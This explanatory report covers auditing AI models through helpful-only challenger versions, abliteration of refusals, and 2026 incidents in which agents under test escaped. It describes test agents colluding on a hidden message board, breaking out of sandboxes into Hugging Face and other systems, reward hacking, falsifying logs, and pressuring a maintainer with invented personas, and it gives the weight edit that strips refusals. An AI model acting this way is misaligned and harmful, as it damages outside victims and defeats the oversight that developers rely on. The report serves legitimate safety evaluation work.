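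Anthropic's influence-campaign tests used different versions of Claude Opus 5 to assess ability and disposition. Anthropic judged from the helpful-only version that the model was well below the ability needed to run a campaign autonomously, and used the ordinary version's refusals to assess its disposition.

Mistaking behaviour created by anti-refusal training for behaviour hidden by safety training can make the production model look worse than it is. Zhao and Dong recommend Jinx as an "unconstrained behavioral baseline" for observing a model's authentic behaviour. If Jinx produces a statement wishing for world domination, a validator who took this recommendation literally might conclude that Qwen3-32B has the same tendency and that safety training conceals it. The control experiment makes it more likely that the anti-refusal examples created the behaviour.

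A helpful-only challenger can also make the production model look better than it is. Suppose a company wants to know whether its production model would resist helping to train a successor with different values. The challenger does the work without objecting, and the validator reports that the production model is cooperative. But the developer trained the challenger to comply with everything, so its compliance doesn't show that the production model would comply. The June study lists this kind of work as a reason to use helpful-only models, because ordinary ones might resist it.

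Ability scores also need careful interpretation, because a helpful-only model may be less capable than the original. Jinx 32B refused none of 100 harmful requests, while Qwen3-32B refused 89%, but Jinx scored 62.6% on GPQA compared with 66.9% for Qwen3-32B. Its mathematics score was also lower, at 80.1% compared with 87.1%, a difference of about 4.5 problems out of 64. A validator who assumed the challenger was undamaged might report that safety training had made Qwen3-32B better at science and mathematics.

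### The objection that refusal is shallow

Many researchers think that refusal is a thin layer over an otherwise unchanged model. If so, removing it should have few side effects. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few words or word fragments of an answer, enough to begin a refusal. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews other evidence that as few as ten adversarial examples can undo safety training and that a single direction in a model's activations can control refusal.

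Abliteration relies on that direction. The editor compares average activations on prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, and scales the difference to a vector $r$ of length one. Each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the model's activations then becomes

$$W' = W - r\,r^\top W$$

so that nothing it writes has any component along $r$. This resembles the edit that sets an activation's position along a direction to zero, except that it is permanent.

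On general knowledge, the evidence mostly supports the objection. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found that abliteration changed scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and an instruction-following test by at most one point. Abliteration may also have made the model more faithful to its sources. The share of court-case summaries flagged as sanitised fell from 12.3% to 3.7%, and a manual check found that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of the offence. Fine-tuned helpful-only models can also keep their general abilities, according to *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* (2025).

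By contrast, the score on TruthfulQA fell by 7.1 points in the court study. *What does abliteration actually cost* found a similar drop in Qwen3.5-27B, which lost 5.8 to 6.9 points on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA but only 0.7 on MMLU. The multiple-choice versions are a weak measure, because patterns in the options can give away the answer. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* cites work in which using such patterns gave two-thirds accuracy without seeing the question. But it also reports that an abliterated model was more likely to state popular falsehoods, even though a probe showed that the model still represented the true answer internally.

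The clearest evidence against the objection comes from a task with nothing to refuse. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) gave the original and abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model the same briefings on 60 Warsaw shares over 18 weeks and asked whether each share would rise or fall. Each of the four models made five attempts at each question, for 5,400 decisions per model, and the originals never refused.

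The abliterated Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the abliterated Qwen model 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Both used fewer hedging words when criticising their own decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.11 in Qwen, so a validator can't apply the same correction to every model. The two Qwen versions followed the format instructions equally well, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the differences between them.

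Fafuła tested only one task, in Polish, on models from one abliteration author. The study did not remove a random direction for comparison, so it is unclear whether the change comes from removing the refusal direction in particular or from editing the weights at all. Either way, the edited model makes different decisions from the original.

Abliteration may change a model's character less than fine-tuning does. The reader who compared styles of compliance found that abliteration left the model's other tendencies largely intact, but that the model still refused some requests. Compliance was also incomplete in the court study, where abliteration raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 14.5% to 55.5%. Validators may therefore have to choose between a challenger that keeps more of the original model's character and one that complies more often.

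The objection seems right that refusals are easy to remove, but that doesn't mean removing them leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Work cited in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) indicates that models may recognise harm separately from refusing it. That would help explain why Jinx could write a harmful answer and then call it inappropriate.

### Checks on the challenger

Before trusting a challenger, a validator should test it as carefully as the production model:

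- Count its refusals on the actual test tasks, and report them separately from failed attempts.
- Give both models harmless tasks that need the same skills. If the challenger does worse, its score on the dangerous tasks is probably too low as well.
- Test it for sandbagging, with and without a stated goal, and read a sample of its transcripts. Anthropic did the second for 500 biology transcripts from its helpful-only Mythos 5.1, and a grading model gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging.
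- Have it review plans that contain known errors. A challenger that approves them will make a poor assistant in uplift trials, whatever it knows.
- Continue some conversations after a harmful answer, to see whether it disowns the answer or abandons the task.
- Tell it in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests. If it ignores the instruction, the validator can't use prompts to limit what it does during the audit.
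- Ask it questions about its goals and values in several contexts, including some that resemble its anti-refusal training. Ask the production model and a copy fine-tuned on harmless data the same questions.
- Build a second challenger by another method or from other data. A behaviour that appears in only one of them probably comes from how the validator made it.
- Confirm that both models receive exactly the same input and run at the same numerical precision. Fafuła had to discard one run because the abliterated Gemma model came with an outdated template that garbled the system prompt. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed with different software, and its main finding did not survive a clean comparison.

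A challenger that fails only the questions about goals and values may still be usable for measuring ability. If it sandbags, its low scores can't support a claim that the production model is safe, but the tasks it solves are still evidence of ability.

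## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion by models under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The incident is the best evidence so far of what can go wrong when a developer runs a less restricted model, although the missing safeguards were only one of its causes.

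The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models ran with "reduced cyber refusals" and without the classifiers that block risky cyber work in production. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a less restricted version of a model that customers already used, and so a challenger in the usual sense. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release.

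### The intrusion and the damage

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the trouble began two months earlier, in May, when agents in training that were supposed to work alone started leaving each other messages on a shared internal server. Some agents also reached the internet. An internal team noticed both. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

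| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement |
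| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained production credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

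### What the agents wanted

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board. The agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

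OpenAI first reported that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already cheated to get the answer they needed to submit, and expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so attacking Hugging Face could not have improved the models' scores.

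That also means the test could have given credit for cheating. A validator who trusted the scores might have concluded that the models were capable of attacks they had never carried out. The runs also weren't independent, because agents were passing each other information.

Some agents tried to falsify the record of what they had done. METR found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, whereas OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its graders or monitors. The two findings are hard to reconcile. Either way, a validator should keep logs where the model under test can't reach them.

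METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and did not check OpenAI's own report or its proposed fixes.

### Separating the causes

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the incident. Its classifiers would have flagged the models' answers to ExploitGym as unsafe. Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. The tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold with the production system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model.

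The result for the classifiers is true but of little use, because the classifiers would have blocked the test itself. The system prompt is more promising, since a developer can leave it on while measuring hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the monitoring of models' written reasoning OpenAI had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In July, however, OpenAI's monitors did not cover these evaluations at all. These are all OpenAI's own retrospective findings, some of them preliminary, and OpenAI knew by then what to look for.

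Removing safeguards doesn't explain why the agents tried to cheat. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward.

An experiment by Anthropic supports the idea that such rewards matter. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with flaws it could exploit to cheat. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

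The difficulty of the tasks also pushed the agents towards cheating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before ((0.93/198)/(0.07/700) ≈ 47). Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. Some agents read the messages, concluded that the others were doing something unethical, and left without joining in.

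Weak isolation let this behaviour harm other companies. The test environment had no direct internet access, but it depended on shared internal systems with flaws that nobody knew about. If the environment had been properly sealed, OpenAI would still have had cheating agents and unreliable scores, but Hugging Face would have been safe. OpenAI also missed several chances to act. The warnings in May and June came from the same kind of activity, and the people who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

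### Testing the next model for the same behaviour

OpenAI later turned ExploitGym's hardest tasks into a honeypot, a simulated environment with tempting targets outside the assigned task. On 1 September OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, pursued those targets in 56% of tests, and that its new model Astra never did. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Astra. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy in either post. Astra's rate is far below both figures, and because the safeguards could not block either model, the gap probably reflects how OpenAI trained them.

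A model that never fails in a test may still fail in use. If OpenAI ran the honeypot 200 times and saw no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper limit of a 95% interval is roughly 3/200). At that rate, about 150 out of 10,000 agents would go outside the task. Astra may also behave better when it recognises a test. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

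### Other incidents in 2026

Other tests went wrong in 2026 too, some of them months earlier, and for partly different reasons. The main cases for which the testers described the set-up are:

| Tester | Models | What was switched off or reduced | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber refusals, classifiers, other production safeguards | Closed, but agents got out |
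| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber classifiers | Open on purpose |
| Irregular, testing for OpenAI | OpenAI models | Some safeguards | Open by mistake |
| Irregular, testing for Anthropic | Three Claude models | Classifiers and monitoring | Open by mistake |
| Same partner, fourth Anthropic case | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cyber safeguards | Open by mistake |

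AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

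OpenAI (2026) reports that, during AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. In a separate test by Irregular, a security testing company, an OpenAI model attacked a real website because its address happened to match the name of the fictional target.

Anthropic's cases show that a model can be dangerous without being helpful-only. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the three models it first reported on had kept their safety training. That training gave little protection, presumably because the models had been told to break into a simulated system, which is a permitted exercise. The fourth case involved an early version of a model, and it isn't clear how much safety training that version had received.

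In the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because it had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, but it revised this view in September. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulation of a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

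Models from Meta and Google were also involved in incidents at Irregular. CTV News reported that one of Meta's models attacked another company after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access, and Willison (2026) noted that Google had confirmed that Gemini hacked three companies in May. It is unclear whether those models had reduced safeguards, so these two cases provide little evidence about the danger of removing them.

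### Theft, misuse and accidental release

The harm in these incidents came from models acting on their own, so the concern about a challenger being stolen or accidentally released rests more on reasoning than on examples.

How much a thief gains depends on how the validator made the challenger. If the validator only turned off filters, the challenger has the same weights as the production model, so stealing it is no worse than stealing the original. A helpful-only model saves the thief the usually easy work of training away refusals. A model that a developer has also trained for dangerous work, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is more valuable to the thief because it includes skills and data the thief might not have. The developer also has to guard every additional copy.

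Anthropic concluded this spring that its Mythos models were capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It must now also consider that a model under test might break into the systems around it. In the three incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to copy themselves out. But the OpenAI agents that took over a research cluster also obtained credentials for the service that stores the company's secrets, which shows that a challenger could provide access to other valuable systems.

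An employee or outside tester with access to an unfiltered model can misuse it without stealing it, by asking for things that the public version would block. People can also run the wrong version by accident, and Anthropic is building controls to stop its staff from doing this with agents that have weaker protections. A company that mistakenly connects customers to a helpful-only model can disconnect them within minutes, but it can't get back weights it publishes by mistake.

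### Keeping the monitors on

A validator can remove a model's refusals and still monitor what the model does. A monitor that only observes shouldn't change the score. OpenAI ran its honeypot this way, with the safeguards recording what they would have blocked.

Monitoring only helps if someone reacts in time. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the intrusion and let the test continue. The agents then took less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so reading transcripts the next day would have been too late. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's new monitor is stricter because it blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

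When the monitor stops a run, the validator can't know whether the model would have gone on to solve the task legitimately. As with refusals, the validator can report two scores, one counting stopped runs as failures and the other counting them as successes. The scores differ by 3 percentage points if the monitor stops 6 of 200 runs, but by 30 points if it stops 60, which makes the result almost useless.

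Monitors also make mistakes. Anthropic tested several on its three main incidents. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, but they would also block much of any hacking test. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken claims that everything was simulated. A validator should therefore also use monitors that check only actions and network traffic.

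Clear instructions take even less effort. Anthropic now asks testers to tell a model what it may attack, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence may be false, and a model that finds internet access despite it may treat that access as part of the exercise. The drawback of the instruction is that a real attacker would not give it, and a cautious model might also avoid some permitted methods. The validator can estimate this effect by running some tasks in a sealed simulation with and without the instruction.

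### Limiting what the challenger can do

The validator could also remove restrictions in one field only. A biology test doesn't require a model that will write malware, so the cyber classifiers can stay on. This would make an escape less likely, though it might lower the scores. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards fired on some unrelated tasks, and the same could happen in a biology test that involves a lot of programming. Removing refusals in one field by fine-tuning is less reliable, because the change can affect the model's behaviour in other fields. Neither method helps with a hacking test, because the validator wants to measure the same ability that makes an escape possible.

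Isolation would have prevented more of the harm than any other precaution. Anthropic now wants cyber tests run in a hardened environment with no internet access, and asks testers to check the environment before every evaluation. It also recommends having the model look for a way out first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

Isolating a test from the internet makes it less realistic. AISI left internet access open because human attackers have it, and a model without it may be unable to download the tools it needs. Adding a web browser raised gpt-oss's biology scores, so a sealed test can underestimate a model that attackers will use online. Giving the model a stored copy of selected web pages and software partly makes up for this, but a validator can't store everything an attacker might look up. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI had tested its environment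 before the incident, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution, since agents often look for other routes when it doesn't. For ExploitGym, it would be better to keep every task for which a human expert has written a working solution, whether or not a model has found one, than to drop the 198 tasks that no model had solved. Dropping them would be simplest, but the test would lose the tasks most likely to reveal a new ability. A smaller problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol's published score would rise from 30.3% to about 39% without any change in the model, assuming it had still solved none of them (0.303 × 898/700).

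### Restricting or deleting the weights

Restricting access to a challenger's weights has little effect on accuracy, but it slows the work and leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. Deleting the weights after the test prevents later theft or accidental publication, but then nobody can repeat the test with better elicitation or find out why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic revised its view of Mythos 5 partly because it reran the model from points in its transcript, which it could not have done after deleting the weights.

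The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved. OpenAI encrypted its research model's weights and moved them to restricted storage, an option between open access and deletion. That seems right for a model that has caused a serious incident. For an ordinary helpful-only version, a developer could keep the weights until it has published its results and others have had a fixed period to question them, then delete the weights but keep the training data and instructions. A model rebuilt from these would not be identical, but it would probably be close enough to check most findings.

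### The risk of not testing

A developer that never ran a less restricted model would avoid all these dangers but know less about what it was releasing. After testing Astra without production safeguards, OpenAI placed the model at its Critical level in cybersecurity and delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening the protections. If OpenAI had tested only the public version, which refuses advanced cyber tasks, it could have mistaken those refusals for a lack of ability. AISI makes a similar argument for its own work, which aims to find such behaviour before more capable models are in wide use.

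OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and attackers won't hold back from using them. Defenders need models that will handle dangerous material. SecurityBrief UK reported that when Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, commercial models' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to run GLM 5.2, an open model, on its own computers.

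This is a good argument for testing less restricted models, but it doesn't justify testing them in a poorly sealed environment. It also doesn't apply equally to every test. A helpful-only model that answers written questions about biology has no tools to attack anyone with, so the developer mainly has to worry about who can use or steal it. An agent that can run code for 30 hours needs much stronger containment. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models until it had agreed on new precautions with the testers. A short delay like that does far less harm than an intrusion or a release without the test. A developer that can't contain a model well enough to test it shouldn't release it either.

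## Access for outside validators

In most of the cases so far, the developer built the challenger, ran the tests and decided what to publish. An outside tester can check that work by reading the developer's report, borrowing the developer's challenger, or fine-tuning a challenger of its own.

| Arrangement | What the tester has to take on trust | Cost | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer builds and tests the challenger | The model, the tests and the report | Low, since some developers do this anyway | Nobody new gets access |
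| Developer lends the challenger | That the challenger is a fair match | Staff time on both sides, and possibly a later release | Weights can stay on the developer's servers, but the tester could misuse the model |
| Tester fine-tunes its own challenger | That the developer supplied the right starting model | Highest, because the tester needs data, computing and skill | Adds another unrestricted model, and may reveal more about the original |

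Testers can fine-tune an open-weight model without anyone's permission. With a closed model, the developer has to provide a fine-tuning service that accepts harmful training data. Giving testers this access adds little risk if customers already have it. Bowen and colleagues found in early 2025 that Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models without restrictions on the data.

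### Why a borrowed challenger is hard to check

Suppose a developer lends its helpful-only model through an API, an interface for querying a model whose weights stay on the developer's servers. The tester wants to know $a$, the share of dangerous tasks that the production model could solve if it tried. The score it sees is

$$c = a - d$$

where $d$ is what the challenger lost because of how the developer made it. If the training taught the challenger new skills, $d$ can be negative. A score of 50% could come from an undamaged challenger ($a$ = 50%) or from one that lost 15 points ($a$ = 65%), and the tester can't tell which.

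The tester can estimate $d$ by running both versions on harmless tasks. If the production model solves 70% of them and the challenger 66%, the estimate of $d$ is 4 points, which puts $a$ at 54%. But this assumes that the challenger lost as much on dangerous tasks as on harmless ones. If its training had weakened only its knowledge of pathogens, the two versions could score the same on harmless tasks and the tester would still underestimate the production model. The tester also can't confirm through an API which weights it is querying. A bank validating a vendor's credit model under SR 26-2 may not be able to inspect the model either, but it can later check the model's predictions against which borrowers default.

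A developer can vouch that an outside validator's findings are consistent with the developer's internal results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Such a statement is easy to provide and reveals no secrets, but the validator has to trust it.

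A tester who can fine-tune the production model can make a second challenger from it and compare the results with those of the borrowed one. Suppose the borrowed challenger solves 130 of 200 tasks and the tester's solves 120, including 18 that the borrowed one failed. The tester's challenger is weaker overall, but those 18 tasks suggest that the borrowed one missed part of what the production model can do. Together, the results raise the lower bound on the production model's capability from 130 tasks to 148, provided the tester can rule out luck and skills that the fine-tuning taught. If the two challengers had solved almost the same tasks, the tester would have more reason to trust the borrowed one, although both might still be sandbagging.

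### Outside tests that beat the developer's

A developer can also get a low score from a capable model by testing it badly. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models.

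Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this was because Anthropic elicited less from the model, perhaps for a good reason, but thinks the company should have explained it. Without that explanation, readers can't tell how much of the gap in scores came from weaker elicitation and how much from other differences in the set-up.

Another example appears to be the buffer overflow case from Meta's cybersecurity tests. Other researchers used better scaffolding and got far higher scores from GPT-4 Turbo than Meta did. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta was wrong to treat the low score as proof that it wasn't.

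How a developer counts attempts can matter as much as who runs the test. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after giving the model several attempts.

Outside tests don't always give higher scores. When SecureBio ran extra biology tests on OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss, the results broadly agreed with OpenAI's own. It is unclear whether any outside tester has exceeded a developer's score by a similar margin on a 2026 model. In 2026, METR disagreed with OpenAI about how often agents had falsified records of their actions, but that dispute concerned behaviour rather than a higher score on the same test.

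### Publishing both sets of results

Bowen and colleagues proposed in March 2025 that developers should have to report results from before and after safety measures are applied. They surveyed what developers had published up to then and found only one developer that had clearly reported both.

| Developer and models | Before safety measures | After safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed scores | Detailed scores |
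| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Tested, but refusal rates not given |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons risks, version unclear | Same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen | Not reported | Brief check of refusals |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Not reported | Not reported |

Developers' labels for less restricted models were also unreliable. Anthropic didn't state how often its "low-refusal" version refused, and the models Meta tested "without guardrails" in cybersecurity still refused some requests. Bowen and colleagues also found that outside testers, including METR and the UK institute, mostly tested models with their safety measures in place, possibly because they couldn't get other versions.

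The two sets of results support different decisions. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses dangerous requests, its developer may be able to offer it through a monitored service but should not publish the weights. A model that lacks these abilities but complies with dangerous requests may be safe to release, though its developer needs better refusal training before building a more capable model.

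One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If the unrestricted model can't do anything dangerous, it hardly matters how often the public version refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal results still show whether the safety measures would work on a more capable successor. That is a good reason to run both tests, but a weaker one for delaying a release until they are finished.

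They want developers to publish at least whether a model has crossed each danger threshold, but not every detail. Developers would give the full results to government institutes, which would write public summaries. They also want governments to get the unrestricted models. They accept that making a helpful-only version just for this purpose adds a security risk, which they would manage by restricting access to that version.

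The survey is out of date because Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers both restricted and less restricted versions. However, unclear labels are still a problem.

### Levels of access

"Access to the model" can mean anything from a chat window to the weights. Charnock and colleagues sorted these kinds of access into three levels in January 2026. The last column applies their levels to audits with a challenger model.

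| Level | What the tester can do | Use in a challenger audit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model, including helpful-only versions, earlier snapshots and versions without classifiers; read its raw reasoning | Measure the gap with the developer's challenger |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune on its own data, see the probabilities of output words, and see how classifiers respond | Build a second challenger |
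| White-box | Also read and change activations, use gradients, set its own training objective and inspect the classifiers | Look for hidden abilities inside the model |

Access to a helpful-only model counts as black-box access if the tester sees only its outputs. A developer can therefore lend its least restricted model and still give the shallowest kind of access. That would be enough to measure the gap between the challenger and the safety-constrained model, but not to determine whether the two are fairly matched.

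Charnock and colleagues treat information and time separately. A tester with white-box access for three days may learn less than one with black-box access for a month, because good elicitation takes repeated attempts. Their Access Level 1 combines black-box access with basic information about training and safeguards. Level 2 combines grey-box access with more detail, and Level 3 combines white-box access with full internal reports. All three levels give testers at least 20 business days.

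They consider Level 2 clearly within developers' reach. Developers had already offered most of its parts at some point, including fine-tuning on a tester's own data. As of January, no outside tester appeared to have had white-box access to a closed model, so the evidence that such access helps came from open models, such as those in the sandbagging audit game.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than most rules by explicitly mentioning helpful-only models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give enough independent testers free access to its most capable public version. They must also let testers use the version of that model with the fewest safeguards against the risk being tested, which can mean a helpful-only version "if it exists". Systemic risks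 include weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model.

For full evaluations, such as those before release, the Code requires "adequate access to the model". This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and other inputs to fine-tuning, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The developer must provide this access to outside testers as well as its own staff. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time, and calls for engineering support to find bugs or refusals that would artificially lower the scores.

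Some developers have no helpful-only version to lend, and because of the words "if it exists", this clause doesn't require them to make one. Another clause partly fills this gap by requiring tests to match at least "the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If likely attackers could train away the model's refusals, the developer presumably has to do so too, or let the tester do it.

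The Code protects testers who publish. A developer can't retaliate against those who follow its rules on access after release, and its disclosure procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The Code also allows comparison with a model already considered safe. A developer can skip outside evaluation for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than this "safe reference model". The reference model must either predate the Code or have passed a full risk assessment, with its report sent to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also have "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics" and no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

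A new model qualifies only if its scores on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities are "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

This reverses the logic of a challenger audit, because a low score now counts in the new model's favour. Suppose the reference model scores 40% on a biology benchmark, and the new model could score 55% but refuses a third of the questions it could answer. The new model would score about 37% and appear safer. Developers should therefore remove refusals from both models before comparing them, or count refusals separately. The Code's elicitation rules support this, but the passage on reference models doesn't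 state it explicitly.

The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the European Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, including by demanding access to models.

### What government testers get

In the UK and the US, government testers have mostly depended on agreements with developers for access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safety classifiers. The developers also shared details of how the safeguards worked, known weaknesses, content policies and classifier scores. This access helps testers find ways around the safeguards, but it doesn't show what the model could do without its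 trained refusals.

Testing time has been short. The UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared with the four working weeks in the EU Code. In 2026 it tested Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with their cyber classifiers off, so it now gets less restricted versions for some purposes. It is unclear whether either institute regularly gets helpful-only models or can fine-tune closed models itself.

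### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the summer of 2026, some outside testers have worked inside the companies for weeks at a time. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

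EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the METR team's company equipment and office space. It also quotes Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability is a weakness of embedded work because outsiders can't rerun a test on an internal model.

Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

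OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

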